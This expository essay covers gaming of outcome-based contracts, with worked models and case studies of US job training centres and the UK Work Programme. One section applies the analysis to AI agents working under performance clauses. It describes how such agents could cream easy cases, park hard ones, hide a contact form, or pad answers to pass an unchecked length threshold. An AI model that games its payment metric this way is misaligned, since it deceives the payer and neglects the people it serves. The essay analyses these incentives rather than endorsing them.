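# Gaming in outcome-based contracts, and what it predicts for performance clauses between AI agents

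## Outcome-based contracts and the ways they are gamed

An outcome-based contract ties some or all of the payment to a measured result rather than to the work done. For example, a city might pay a charity for each homeless person still housed after a year, regardless of what the charity spent on staff and beds. British sources usually call this payment by results. The practice goes back at least to nineteenth-century education in the UK, according to *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015), a review by the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament. The auditors counted 52 schemes in six government departments, with budgets of at least £15 billion, though only part of that money depended on results.

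In an outcome-based contract, a payer buys a result and a contractor earns money by producing it. Either can be a person, a firm, a public body or an AI agent (a system that uses a language model to take actions for a user). Contractors game the contract when they raise the measured result, or the payment for it, without a matching gain in what the payer wanted. They have often done this, and much of this gaming involves neither a lie nor a breach of contract.

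### From the result to the trigger

Some schemes described as outcome-based pay for outputs instead of outcomes. The National Audit Office cites a British aid project in Tanzania that aimed to control malaria but paid for the number of bed nets providers handed out. Handing out nets, the output, does not guarantee fewer infections, the outcome.

Even an outcome-based contract has to narrow the outcome down to an exact event that triggers payment. *Setting and measuring outcomes*, a guide from the Government Outcomes Lab, a research centre at Oxford University, gives the example of a scheme for unemployed young people. The outcome is that a young person has a job, the measure is the employer's confirmation, and the trigger is continuous employment of at least 16 hours a week for a set period. The payer owes the money even if the job ends the day after that period.

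A performance clause is any term that makes a payment, penalty or right depend on a stated result, such as a builder's penalty for finishing late. The verifier decides whether the clause has been triggered, and may be the payer, a third party, an AI judge or a program. The UK government's *Glossary of Key Terms* for outcome-based schemes suggests keeping the people who make decisions separate from those who gain from the payment, which is not the case when a contractor counts its own successes.

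Impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contractor. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the payer needs an estimate of it, called the baseline. When British officials planned the Work Programme, a scheme for the long-term unemployed, they expected that 28% of participants would find work without the programme and 36% with it, so about seven in nine of the expected jobs would have come anyway. British writers call such results deadweight. A payer who pays a listed price for each person's result also pays for deadweight, unless the prices allow for it. A payer who compares the whole group with a similar group outside the scheme can pay only for the difference, but has to find that comparison group.

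### Why payers buy results

Payers tie payment to results because they cannot see effort. *Contract theory* (2016), the Nobel Prize's account of the work that won that year's economics prize, explains that an employer usually sees only an imperfect measure of performance and has to base the contract on it. In this theory, a manager's pay should depend on the firm's share price relative to a baseline, the share prices of similar firms, because the share price alone would reward managers for good luck and punish them for bad. The theory also holds that the harder it is to infer effort from performance, the less pay should depend on performance.

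The other reason to pay for outcomes is that a payer may not know how to achieve them, for example how to stop people reoffending, and may prefer to let the contractor choose the method. The UK government's glossary calls this a "black box" approach. Supporters expect it to produce new ideas, but the National Audit Office found limited evidence that the claimed benefits had arrived. Some providers told the auditors that it discourages new approaches, because trying something new costs money and adds risk, so a firm whose income depends on results sticks to what it knows. The approach also leaves the payer with little ground for objecting to how the contractor met the target.

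### Creaming, parking and metric manipulation

Creaming means choosing or favouring the cases most likely to produce a paid result. A job agency creams when it fills its places with recent graduates. (The Government Outcomes Lab reserves "cherry picking" for selection at the door and "creaming" for favouritism among people already inside; here one word covers both.)

Parking means accepting hard cases and giving them little or no help. For example, an employment agency parks a man who has been out of work for ten years if it enrols him and then never calls him again.

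Metric manipulation means changing what counts as a result, when or how results are counted or reported, or what they are compared with. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a state test in order to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

The kinds of gaming overlap in practice. If a contract rewards a fall in referrals to a public agency, a provider can stop referring people who need the agency, which both neglects hard cases and changes the count. Some payers look for such moves in advance. *Payment by Results* (Mason, Fullwood and colleagues, 2015), a literature review for the National Audit Office, describes a drug and alcohol recovery pilot whose designers ran a gaming exercise to see how providers might behave. The designers also dropped employment from the list of paid outcomes because they could not confidently attribute it to the provider.

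### When helping a case pays

*Contractual Acrobatics*, a conference paper on public service contracts, explains that creaming and parking recur because participants differ in how much their support costs and how likely they are to trigger payment. A little algebra shows how these differences encourage both practices.

In the standard model, which Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out, the payer sees the outcome but not the action behind it, and the contractor takes whichever action has the highest expected payment minus cost. Suppose the payer gives a price *p* for each success. A case left alone succeeds with probability *q₀*, so it is worth *p* × *q₀* to the contractor. A case that gets help succeeds with probability *q₁* and costs *c*, so it is worth *p* × *q₁* − *c*. The contractor helps only if

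*p* × (*q₁* − *q₀*) > *c*

The price times the added chance of success must exceed the cost of help. This condition does not include the person's need.

Suppose a contractor has 100 cases, 50 easy and 50 hard. The payer gives 1,000 per success, and helping a case costs the contractor 200. Without help, 40% of the easy cases and 5% of the hard ones succeed. Help raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points for an easy case and 10 points for a hard one. Helping an easy case therefore adds 250 to the contractor's expected revenue, a gain of 50 after costs, while helping a hard case adds 100, a loss of 100. So the contractor helps the easy cases and leaves the hard ones without help.

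| Contractor helps | Successes | Caused by the contractor | Payer spends | Cost of help | Contractor earns | Payer's spending per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.5 | 0 | 22,500 | 0 | 22,500 | – |
| Easy cases only | 35 | 12.5 | 35,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2,800 |
| Everyone | 40 | 17.5 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | about 2,290 |

The contractor collects payment for 35 successes but caused only 12.5 of them, so each extra success costs the payer 2,800 rather than the contract price of 1,000. The top row may be the most uncomfortable for the payer, because a contractor that does nothing still earns 22,500. All the useful work in the middle row adds only 2,500 to that.

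The figures also show what the other kinds of gaming are worth. A contractor that could choose its cases would earn 45,000 by filling all 100 places with easy ones. If it reports its own results, it can earn 1,000 by inventing one success, as much as it gains by helping twenty easy cases.

The obvious fix is to pay more for hard cases. Help costs 200 and raises a hard case's chance of success by 10 points, so the contractor gains from helping only if the price exceeds 2,000 (200 divided by 0.10), twice the price for an easy case. At 2,100 the contractor would help everybody. But the payer has to know what help costs and how much it adds to set that price, and the contractor usually knows both better. If help adds only 8 points, the threshold is 2,500. At 2,100 the contractor would then still not help hard cases, and the payer would pay about twice as much for those that succeed unaided. The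 National Audit Office found that payers struggled to set such prices at the right level. Dütting and colleagues note more generally that optimal contracts depend on exact knowledge of costs and probabilities, and are sensitive to small errors in them. A higher price for hard cases also gives the contractor a motive to label easy cases as hard, if it does the labelling.

Subtracting a baseline lowers what the payer spends per extra success, but it doesn't reduce parking. Suppose the payer gives 1,000 only for each success beyond the 22.5 that would have happened anyway. Spending per extra success falls to 1,000. The deduction is the same whatever the contractor does, so it doesn't change which cases are worth helping. The contractor's expected profit falls from 25,000 to 2,500. If the cases succeed or fail independently, luck alone moves the count by three or four successes in a typical round,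 which is enough to turn that profit into a loss. The low profit and the risk of a loss support the National Audit Office's view that few providers would bid for a contract that paid only for results above the baseline.

The example assumes a contractor that can tell easy cases from hard ones and cares only about money. But charities have to pursue their charitable aims, and some will help hard cases at a loss for as long as they can afford to.

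### Unmeasured work

In the example, all successes are equally good and the verifier counts them correctly. Most work has aspects that no payment trigger measures, which causes problems even when all the cases are alike. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that strong incentive pay for one measured task draws effort away from unmeasured ones. Their main illustration is a teacher whose salary depends on test scores. Critics of such pay expected teachers to spend more time drilling what the test covers and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

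Holmstrom and Milgrom's sharpest version concerns home remodelling. A homeowner wants the job finished on time, which is easy to measure, but also wants courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, which are hard to measure. The job is worthless if the builder gives these no attention. The builder has a single stock of attention to divide, and for a fixed fee will do a certain amount of work and split it as the homeowner prefers. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, the builder earns more from an hour spent on punctuality than from an hour spent on care, so all the attention goes to punctuality and the job loses its value. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although commercial construction contracts often do, since commercial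 buyers can specify and monitor quality. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners keep changing the design and would nullify the clause.

The result depends on two assumptions. The contractor must be willing to do some unrewarded work, or a fixed fee would buy nothing, and the tasks must compete for effort. If teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach thinking, the case for rewarding test scores is stronger. Under the theory, the payer can still use performance pay by monitoring quality as well as quantity, as factories that pay by the piece often do. The payer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong performance pay for the first worker doesn't draw effort away from the other tasks.

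Goodhart's law extends the worry from effort to measurement. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Marilyn Strathern with the familiar general form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. An employer's letter is good evidence of a job while nobody earns money from such letters. Once each letter is worth 1,000, some will describe jobs that exist only to produce the letter, and past data on how well letters track employment will no longer help the payer.

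### Performance clauses between AI agents

A performance clause between two AI agents is the same kind of term, in an agreement that the agents make or carry out for their users. Suppose an online shop's agent hires a support company's agent to handle complaints. The shop pays $2 per complaint, and the trigger for payment is seven days without another message from the customer. A third agent, the verifier, reads the message log each night and releases the money. The support company's agent can cream by taking password problems first, park the disputed refunds, or manipulate the metric by making the contact form hard to find. Some customers would have stopped writing without any help, so the clause needs a baseline, which it lacks.

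Agents may draft the clause, do the work, and enforce the result, and one agent can hold two of these jobs. For example, the support company's agent might negotiate the seven-day rule and then work under it, knowing from the start how many customers fall silent for reasons unrelated to good service.

Experiments with AI contractors have begun to test whether the economics of human contractors applies to them, but the question is still open. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue for treating an AI agent as maximising payment minus cost. Part of their argument conflates the agent with the company that supplies it, which does want revenue above its computing bill. They acknowledge that how the agents themselves respond to incentives is less clear and depends on training. The company's motive is enough for some kinds of gaming, since it can set its agent to use less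 computation on each task even if the agent wants nothing.

An imperfect payment trigger may become more dangerous as the contractor becomes more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a stand-in for the true goal will cause catastrophe unless the stand-in contains an astronomical amount of information about that goal. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, the same kind of stand-in can still do some good. The proof concerns reward functions, not contract payments, but it suggests that a clause that worked with a weak contractor may fail with a strong one.

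In late 2026 most customers still pay for AI by the token (the unit of text that a model processes) or by subscription. Outcome-based pricing is available, and several prominent providers promote it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite Amazon's 2026 guidance, which suggests that a company delegating recruitment to AI pay one sum for each successful candidate screened and another for each hire. Such a contract is between a business and a supplier, and an AI agent does the work. Clauses in which AI also sets the terms or judges the result are more experimental.

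Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe one such clause, from an experiment by Saig and colleagues. An AI service can route a task to any of three language models, now several years old, and the payer cannot see which one it used. The payer wants it to use the best and most expensive model. The payer can see the answer's length for free, and can also pay to have another AI model write a reference answer and compare the two. The best contract the researchers computed checks short answers and pays $0.47 for those that compare favourably with the reference. It pays $0.03 for long answers without checking them. This contract left the payer 14% better off than the best contract based on length alone.

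In the calculation, which uses stored benchmark data, the contractor chooses only the model. If it could also pad its answers at no cost, it would earn more by padding a short answer past the length threshold whenever that answer had less than about a 6% chance of passing the check (0.03 divided by 0.47).

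## American job training centres and the timing of results

The Job Training Partnership Act, which Congress passed in 1982, paid for job training for poor Americans through more than 620 local centres. It aimed to raise what trainees could earn over the rest of their working lives. Nobody can wait that long to judge a centre, so the Department of Labor judged centres mainly by how many trainees had a job on the day they left the programme. Centres that did well received extra money. The scheme ran until 2000, and economists know a good deal about it because it included a large randomised trial.

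### The award and the standard

The awards were modest for most centres and very large for a few. Courty and Marschke (2011), in *The JTPA Incentive System*, put the average award in 1987 at about $120,000, or 7% of a centre's budget, and the largest at 57%. Centres had to spend at least 70% of an award on training. They could have used the rest to raise staff salaries by up to 15%, but only three of 30 administrators in a survey said they paid such bonuses. Courty and Marschke suggest that centres also wanted awards because a bigger budget let them help more clients, mayors boasted of awards, and managers built careers on them.

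The most important measure was the share of people leaving between July and the following June who had a job on their exit date. Because this was an average, a centre gained nothing by serving more people, and could do better by leaving money unspent than by enrolling someone likely to lower it. Mississippi responded by rewarding centres that spent at least 85% of their budgets. The measure also gave centres credit for deadweight, since a trainee who arrived with a job and left with the same job counted as a success.

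To win an award, a centre generally had to beat its own standard, which the Department predicted from local conditions and the kinds of people enrolled. In one worked example, the national starting point is an employment rate of 62.4%. The centre's standard falls to 56.6% because local unemployment is higher than average and more of its trainees are on welfare, among other differences. Because the standard is based on the results of other training centres, it isn't a baseline for how trainees would have fared without training. Many states paid the full award to a centre that just reached its standard and nothing more for exceeding it.

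### Choosing the exit date

A trainee might take one course, then another, then get help with job applications, so somebody had to decide when the person had left. Under an earlier federal programme the centres decided, and some kept people enrolled for two or three years after the last contact, because trainees could not count as failures until they left. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that the Department then required centres to record an exit once a trainee had gone 90 days without any training service. The Department wanted to stop centres from hiding failures while leaving them some time to find people jobs.

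Within those 90 days the centre could still pick the date, and the best way to raise the employment rate was simple:

1. If the trainee has a job on the last day of training, record the exit that day. Waiting is risky, because about a quarter of those with a job on their exit date had left it three months later.
2. If the trainee has no job, keep the file open and record the exit on the first day of any job.
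3. If no job has turned up by day 90, record a failure.

Suppose a woman finishes a course on 1 March without a job, and works in a warehouse from 20 April to 5 May. The centre records a failure if it closes her file on 1 March or on 30 May, when the 90 days run out, but a success if it closes the file on 20 April.

Centres faced a second decision at the end of June, when they usually had some jobless people who had finished training less than 90 days before. A centre could record their exits then or leave them for the next year's figures. For example, a centre might have a standard of 64%, 200 exits already recorded and 20 jobless people whose exits it had not yet recorded.

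| Employed among the 200 exits | Best move on 30 June | Final rate for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (75%) | Record all 20 failures, since the award is safe | 68.2% |
| 134 (67%) | Record 9 and hold 11 until July | 64.1% |
| 120 (60%) | Record all 20, since the award is already lost | 54.5% |

In the bottom row the centre makes a bad year worse so that the next one starts clean.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Courty and Marschke looked for both patterns using data from the randomised trial on when people finished training, formally left and worked. They summarise the results in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011). If centres had recorded every exit on the last day of training, 47.0% of trainees would have had a job at exit. By choosing when to record exits, the centres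 raised this to 58.3%.

Not all of those 11.3 percentage points are gaming. Finding work takes time, so a job that starts six weeks after a course may well be a result of it. In the June pattern, centres far above or far below their standard (the top and bottom rows of the table) were quicker than centres close to it to release jobless people who had finished late in the year. This is harder to defend, because a trainee's need for more time doesn't depend on how close the centre is to an award.

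Centres also gamed the wage measure, the average wage of trainees who left with a job. When a trainee changed employers within the 90 days and the second job paid less, the centre was more likely to have recorded the exit during the first job.

Courty and Marschke argue that choosing dates harmed trainees. Training raised earnings less at the centres that manipulated dates most. Centres were more likely to cut training short suddenly in June, and people who trained in June gained less. Courty and Marschke conclude that watching files took up staff time that would otherwise have gone to training. The comparison between centres is the weaker evidence because the trial covered only 16 of them, and a badly run centre might both train poorly and manipulate its dates. The June findings are more persuasive because they follow the award calendar, although people who train in June may differ from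 other trainees.

### New measures and new responses

In 1988 the Department began moving the measurement date to 13 weeks after exit, and by the early 1990s it had dropped the measures taken at exit. Auditors had complained that centres were offering quick help finding a job instead of training with lasting value. The new measures included weeks worked and earnings, so a single well-timed day of work would no longer be enough for a good score.

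In 1994 Courty and Marschke telephoned managers at the centres from the trial to ask how they had responded. Nine of the 11 who answered this part of the survey said staff had begun to follow trainees through the 13 weeks. One centre called at weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 and offered further help to anyone out of work. Another paid for childcare, transport and clothing. Some asked employers to be patient with struggling trainees. The help and the calls stopped after week 13.

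Some of this was probably good for trainees. Three months in a job is a better result than one day, and childcare may keep a parent in work. But the abrupt stop suggests that centres were aiming at the new date much as they had aimed at the old one. The evidence is thin, since the managers answered from memory.

The Department also dropped a measure of cost per employed trainee because it believed the measure discouraged longer courses. It did, but this turned out to be useful. Marschke's 2002 study, described in the book by Heckman and colleagues, found that centres offered more classroom vocational training after the change. This was the longest and most expensive of the main kinds of training, and it raised earnings least. The later measurement date seems to have encouraged better training, but dropping the cost measure offset the gain. Administrators could see that centres were responding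 to a measure, but without data on impact they could not tell whether the response was bad.

Courty and Marschke later tested for something close to Goodhart's law and found some evidence that the 13-week measures became less correlated with the true goal once awards depended on them.

The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced the scheme in 2000, moved the date again, to six months, and added a comparison of trainees' earnings before and after the programme. That comparison is flawed because people often enrol just after their earnings have dropped, so their earnings would tend to recover even if the training were worthless. Courty and Marschke proposed instead measuring employment on a random date within a long window. A centre that doesn't know the date has a reason to keep people in work throughout.

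### Measured results and real gains

Better timing would have helped only if employment soon after training was a good sign that the training had worked. The randomised trial, the National JTPA Study, made it possible to check this. In the late 1980s, 16 centres let researchers randomly assign about 20,000 accepted applicants either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group that could not for 18 months. The study took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate, which helps explain why the Department did not pay centres on impact measured this way.

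Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used the trial to compare the official measures with real gains among adults. A trial can show the average gain for a type of person, such as women who had not finished school, but not the gain for any one person, because nobody is in both the treatment and control groups. The researchers therefore formed 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education, race, work history, welfare receipt and training centre. For each group, they estimated the programme's effect on earnings and calculated the average score on each measure. If the measures were good guides, the groups with high scores would also have large gains.

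The table shows how much larger or smaller a group's earnings gain tended to be when its score was higher. The gains cover the 18 or 30 months after people entered the trial.

| Measure | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at exit, per extra dollar | −$578 | −$1,730 | +$465 | −$1,406 |
| Weekly earnings 13 weeks later, per extra dollar | −$4 | −$12 | +$7 | −$21 |
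| Employment at exit, per 10 percentage points | −$12 | −$207 | +$254 | +$367 |
| Employment 13 weeks later, per 10 percentage points | +$151 | −$187 | +$258 | +$1,872 |

For women, seven of the eight relationships are negative. The employment measures look better for men. But only three of the 16 figures are statistically significant even at the lenient 10% level: a negative one for women's wages at exit and two positive ones for men's employment. No measure explains more than about 8% of the variation in earnings gains. Heckman and colleagues conclude that the correlation is essentially zero. Measures taken at 13 weeks were usually a worse guide to earnings gains than those taken at exit, so the reform that made dates harder to manipulate did not clearly bring the measures closer to the goal.

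The low explanatory power partly reflects noise in the estimated gains, which no measure could predict. But of six other studies that Heckman and colleagues review, four agree with theirs and two are more mixed. One of the four, by Burghardt and Schochet, used a randomised trial of Job Corps, another federal training programme. It compared centres that had ranked in the top third nationally for three years running with centres that had ranked in the bottom third, and found no systematic difference in how much they helped people. The study most favourable to the performance measures looked at a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Everyone received much the same training for the same occupation, so early results were more likely to reflect later ones.

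Heckman and colleagues test whether the measures steered centres towards the right people. If the awards made staff work harder and so added $100 to every trainee's gain, the test would not detect it. It could also miss harm from choosing the wrong service. In their example, one group gains 100 from classroom training and 40 from job-search help, but scores better on the official measure after job-search help. A centre seeking the award gives the group job-search help, so the group misses out on a further gain of 60. Data collected afterwards would show the gain of 40 but not the missed 60.

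### Whether centres creamed, and whether it mattered

The evidence that the scheme encouraged creaming, as critics expected, is mixed. Cragg (1995) found more creaming in states with stronger incentives. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, reviewed the research and concluded that such systems had induced creaming without raising the average impact of training. But Heckman, Smith and Taber, in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, found that caseworkers at a single centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, favoured disadvantaged applicants.

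These findings can all be true. The award went to the centre, but caseworkers often chose whom to accept, and they had little to gain personally and may have taken the job to help the worst off. Their preferences can shape the results of a study of one office, while a comparison of states reflects differences in the strength of the incentive. States also encouraged centres to accept disadvantaged applicants. By 1988, nine of the 16 states with centres in the trial were rewarding centres for enrolling target groups such as school dropouts, and a centre's performance standard fell when it took more welfare recipients.

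Studies also differ in which stage of selection they examine. A centre can have many employable trainees without having turned anyone away. In the book by Heckman and colleagues, Heckman and Smith follow people from eligibility through awareness and application to acceptance. They find that creaming was important in the programme, but that eligibility rules, people's own choices and not knowing about the programme also explain much of who took part.

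Creaming wastes training only if the people it favours gain less than those it excludes. If strong and weak candidates each gain $800 from a course, a centre that picks the strong ones inflates its employment rate but still produces the same extra income. The payer gets the full benefit of the training but a misleading picture of how good the centre is.

The trial suggests that this was roughly the situation. Heckman and colleagues compared the earnings of people offered training with those of the control group at each point in the distribution, such as the median. For women, the difference was zero in the bottom fifth, where people earned nothing with or without the programme, and about $800 over 18 months at nearly every point from there to the top tenth, where it was larger. For men, the pattern was less regular but also showed little cost from creaming. Reading these differences as individual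 gains assumes that training leaves people's earnings ranking unchanged, which a trial cannot confirm.

Comparing types of people requires no such assumption, and gives mixed results. Women on welfare gained more over 30 months than other women, so a centre that avoided them would have missed some of the possible gains. Among men, those who already had a job gained most over 18 months, so creaming would have helped. Most of the other differences were too uncertain to interpret. Heckman and colleagues conclude that creaming brought at most a modest gain or loss in efficiency. They also cite research showing that caseworkers cannot predict who will benefit, in which case a centre that stopped creaming might not have chosen any better.

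None of this settles whether creaming was fair. The Act directed centres to help people facing serious barriers to employment, and someone rejected for being hard to place loses the chance of training, whatever the effect on average results. The concern persisted under the successor programme. In 2002 government auditors reported that the need to meet performance levels might be the main factor in deciding who received services locally.

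## The UK Work Programme and the claimants left without help

The American scheme dealt with hard cases mainly by lowering a training centre's standard when it enrolled more of them. Britain's Work Programme instead offered contractors up to four times as much for some unemployed people as for others. The Department for Work and Pensions ran the programme, which took in nearly two million people between 2011 and 2017 and cost about £2.9 billion, according to the Department's impact assessment, *The Work Programme* (Kay and Marlow, 2020). The Department believed that contractors on earlier schemes had "parked" hard cases, leaving them without help, and it wanted the higher payments to stop this.

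### What contractors were paid for

The Department divided Great Britain into 18 areas and signed 40 contracts with 18 prime contractors, most of them private firms. A prime contractor could help people itself or pay subcontractors to do it, and it chose its own methods. Each area had two or three prime contractors, and the Department assigned claimants to them at random. A contractor therefore could not choose only easy cases, but it could decide how much help each person got over the next two years.

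Contractors could earn three kinds of payment:

- an attachment fee for taking a person on, which shrank over time and ended in 2014
- a job outcome payment once the person had worked for a total of three or six months, depending on the group
- a sustainment payment for every further four weeks in work, up to a limit.

*Support for All in the UK Work Programme?* (Rees, Whitworth and Carter, 2014) estimates that roughly 10% of a contractor's potential income came from the attachment fee, 25% from the job outcome and 65% from sustainment. The Work Programme's predecessor, the Flexible New Deal, paid about 40% at the start. A British contractor earned nothing for a claimant's single well-timed day of work, though such a day could count as a success for an American training centre.

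The Department sorted people into nine payment groups, mostly by the benefit they were claiming. The table gives the most a contractor could earn for one person in six of those groups, excluding the attachment fee. The figures come from the National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014), an audit with the same title as the impact assessment.

| Payment group | Maximum payment |
|---|---|
| Disability-benefit claimants who volunteered | £3,300 |
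| Jobseekers aged 18 to 24 | £3,410 |
| Jobseekers aged 25 and over | £3,995 |
| Jobseekers leaving prison | £5,110 |
| New disability-benefit claimants | £5,900 |
| Disability-benefit claimants moved from an older incapacity benefit | £13,120 |

Disability benefit here means Employment and Support Allowance, which is paid to people whose health limits their ability to work. Actual prices were often lower because firms had offered discounts on job outcome payments to win the contracts.

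### Green, amber and red

Rees and colleagues interviewed four prime contractors and 14 of their subcontractors in two areas, and held focus groups with others. One subcontractor said advisers gave every claimant a colour on the first day. A green claimant got a target date for starting work, an action plan and one or two meetings a week. An amber claimant had a later target date and some activity at least once a fortnight. The subcontractor said that for a red claimant "it could be a phone call once a month", and added that parking was happening, although people avoided the word.

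The colours did not correspond to the payment groups. The price is the same for everyone in a group, so a contractor has reason to sort people by what help costs and how much it improves their chances. One provider's client carried a mirror in his pocket to ward off evil spirits, but his price was among the lowest because he claimed the ordinary jobseeker's benefit. Some people in the higher-priced groups needed little help, which made them ideal clients.

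Some providers disliked what they were doing. One expected that perhaps half its clients would never find work within the two years or bring in any money, and admitted to "a level of parking". Another argued that outsiders could mistake slow progress for neglect. A person with a drug problem may need treatment before an employment adviser can help, and early payments for easy cases keep the business running in the meantime. Rees and colleagues also found parking unrelated to money, where advisers with heavy caseloads didn't know which specialist to send someone to.

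The interviews show that some contractors parked people, but not how many did. Rees and colleagues looked for broader evidence in the official results and found that disabled participants got fewer jobs than others in every one of the 40 contracts. Disabled people face extra barriers to work, so some gap would probably have appeared even if everyone had received the same help. Younger single parents did worse than other young claimants in most contracts, but older single parents tended to do better than other claimants their age.

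Prices also did not vary by area. *Spatial Creaming and Parking?* (Whitworth, 2021) analysed 1.9 million programme starts and found that contractors achieved less, and so earned less per person, in more deprived areas. Contractors neglecting these areas would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of jobs there.

### How much people differed within a group

Paying one price per payment group would have done little harm if the people in each group had been much alike. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, tested whether they were, using Understanding Society, the UK's largest household survey. They identified 933 respondents who met the entry rules for four payment groups that together made up about 90% of referrals. About a year later, they had usable employment data for 528 of these people, 18% of whom had worked long enough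 to trigger a job outcome payment.

Carter and Whitworth then built a statistical model that estimated each person's chance of lasting work from their characteristics, and a second model that used only the payment group. The payment group explained almost nothing, because nearly all the variation in people's chances lay within the groups. When Carter and Whitworth ranked people by the first model's estimates, about 37% of the top tenth had found lasting work, compared with less than 2% of the bottom tenth.

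Each tenth held only slightly more than 50 people, so 37% is about 20 people and 2% is one. Carter and Whitworth also ranked the same people they had used to fit the model, which usually makes a model look better than it is. But many contractors had set aside the Department's groups and built their own, which is consistent with the finding that benefit type is a poor guide to a person's chances.

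As an alternative, Carter and Whitworth considered setting a price for each claimant in inverse proportion to that person's estimated chance of finding work. If a job for someone in the tenth with the best chances paid £1,000, a job for someone in the tenth with the worst would pay more than £18,000. They thought individual estimates were too error-prone and preferred three broad groups: a low price for the 30% of claimants with the best chances, a medium price for the next 30% and a high price for the remaining 40%. Australia already used a similar system with four streams. Carter and Whitworth warned that grouping would not fully solve the problem, since Australia had needed repeated reforms to deal with parking, people placed in the wrong stream and gaming by providers.

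The survey shows who is likely to find work, but not how much help would improve their chances, which is what the contractor's decision depends on. Inverse pricing makes both people in the example equally worth helping if help costs the same for each and raises their chances by the same proportion, say from 37% to 40.7% and from 2% to 2.2%. If a serious illness means that help won't improve someone's chances, no price will make helping them worthwhile for the contractor.

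Ministers knew that the payment groups were crude. Chris Grayling, then employment minister, told a parliamentary committee that he had wanted something simple to administer, with "no scope for debate and discussion". His argument had merit, because the Department already knew which benefit each person claimed and a contractor could not change it.

### What the auditors found in 2014

By March 2014 the first groups of claimants had completed their two years. The National Audit Office compared their results with what the Department and the contractors had expected. A result meant six months of work for the jobseekers and three months for the disability-benefit claimants.

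| Share finding lasting work | Jobseekers aged 25 and over | New disability-benefit claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' bids | 42% | 24% |
| Department's expectation | 39% | 22% |
| Department's minimum | 33% | 22% |
| Actual result | 27% | 11% |
| Earlier schemes | 26% and 34% | 12% |

The two figures for earlier jobseeker schemes come from the short-lived Flexible New Deal and the longer-running New Deal 25 Plus. The auditors preferred the Flexible New Deal as a comparison for a young programme. Results were also improving, and the latest monthly group of jobseekers to finish had reached 32%.

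Contractors had cut planned spending on claimants who were harder to help. Across 20 contracts, they had planned in their bids to spend an average of £1,360 on each new disability-benefit claimant, but they now planned to spend £630, or 54% less. They planned to spend more, £870, on each jobseeker aged 25 and over, although they were paid less for helping this group.

Contractors told the auditors that disability-benefit claimants brought in less money per person given actual results, and the figures support this. If 24% of these claimants had found work, as the bids assumed, the maximum price of £5,900 would have brought in at most £1,416 per person. At the actual rate of 11%, it brought in at most £649. Each sum is slightly more than contractors planned to spend at the time. The same calculation for jobseekers aged 25 and over gives £1,079. The price for a disability-benefit claimant was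 48% higher, but the chance of earning it was less than half that for these jobseekers. The maximum price would have had to be about £9,800 to bring in as much per person.

This doesn't show whether contractors cut spending because few of these claimants were finding jobs, or whether few found jobs because contractors spent so little on them. Each effect would reinforce the other.

The Department's second defence against parking was a set of minimum service standards, but it let the contractors write them. They produced 212 standards, and only four of the 18 contractors set different ones for different groups of claimants. The Department could not monitor the standards effectively. It later checked a sample of case files and found that 46% of participants had had no contact with their contractor for two months. This was a poor test of parking, however, because the sample included people who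 had already left the programme.

The Public Accounts Committee's *Work programme* (2014), a report by the MPs who examine public spending, concluded that the higher prices had not stopped parking. It cited a draft of the Department's own evaluation, which found no clear relationship between a person's payment group and the support they received. Contractors could also have produced this result by ignoring the groups and responding to individual needs, as some told the auditors they were doing. The spending figures are harder to reconcile with that explanation.

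### Bonuses for every contractor

The contracts also offered a bonus for outstanding results. The Department estimated how many people would find work without any programme and set the minimum 10% above that. It paid £1,000 for each job beyond 118% of the minimum, so the bonus started at about 30% above the estimate.

The contract measured a contractor's performance by dividing the job outcomes in a year by the number of people referred that year. But most of those outcomes came from people referred in earlier years. Suppose a contractor receives 1,000 people one year and 600 the next, and 27% of each intake trigger a job outcome payment a year after arriving. In the second year the contractor has 270 job outcomes and 600 referrals, a score of 45%. If the bonus threshold is 39%, or 234 job outcomes, the contractor earns a £36,000 bonus even though its 27% success rate is well below the minimum.

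Referrals did fall, and by 2014 the Department expected all 40 contracts to qualify for bonuses, at a cost of £31 million for 2014–15. With an accurate measure, the bonuses would have cost £6 million. For the years up to 2017–18, the expected cost was £61 million, compared with £17 million under an accurate measure. Contractors did not have to manipulate anything, since they did not control the number of referrals.

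The same formula had caused the opposite problem at the start, when referrals were high and few people had been in work long enough to count. Contractors could gain a bigger share of referrals by outperforming a local rival, but only if they met the minimum, and all of them struggled to do so early on. The Department had to change the contracts before it could move claimants to the better performers.

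The contract's performance measure also made it hard to dismiss a weak contractor. In March 2014 the Department decided to end Newcastle College Group's contract in North Yorkshire because it judged the company's performance poor. But the company had not fallen short on that measure, so the Department could not claim a breach. It had to use a voluntary break clause and negotiate the cost of leaving. The Public Accounts Committee noted that the company might still be entitled to a bonus for its final year.

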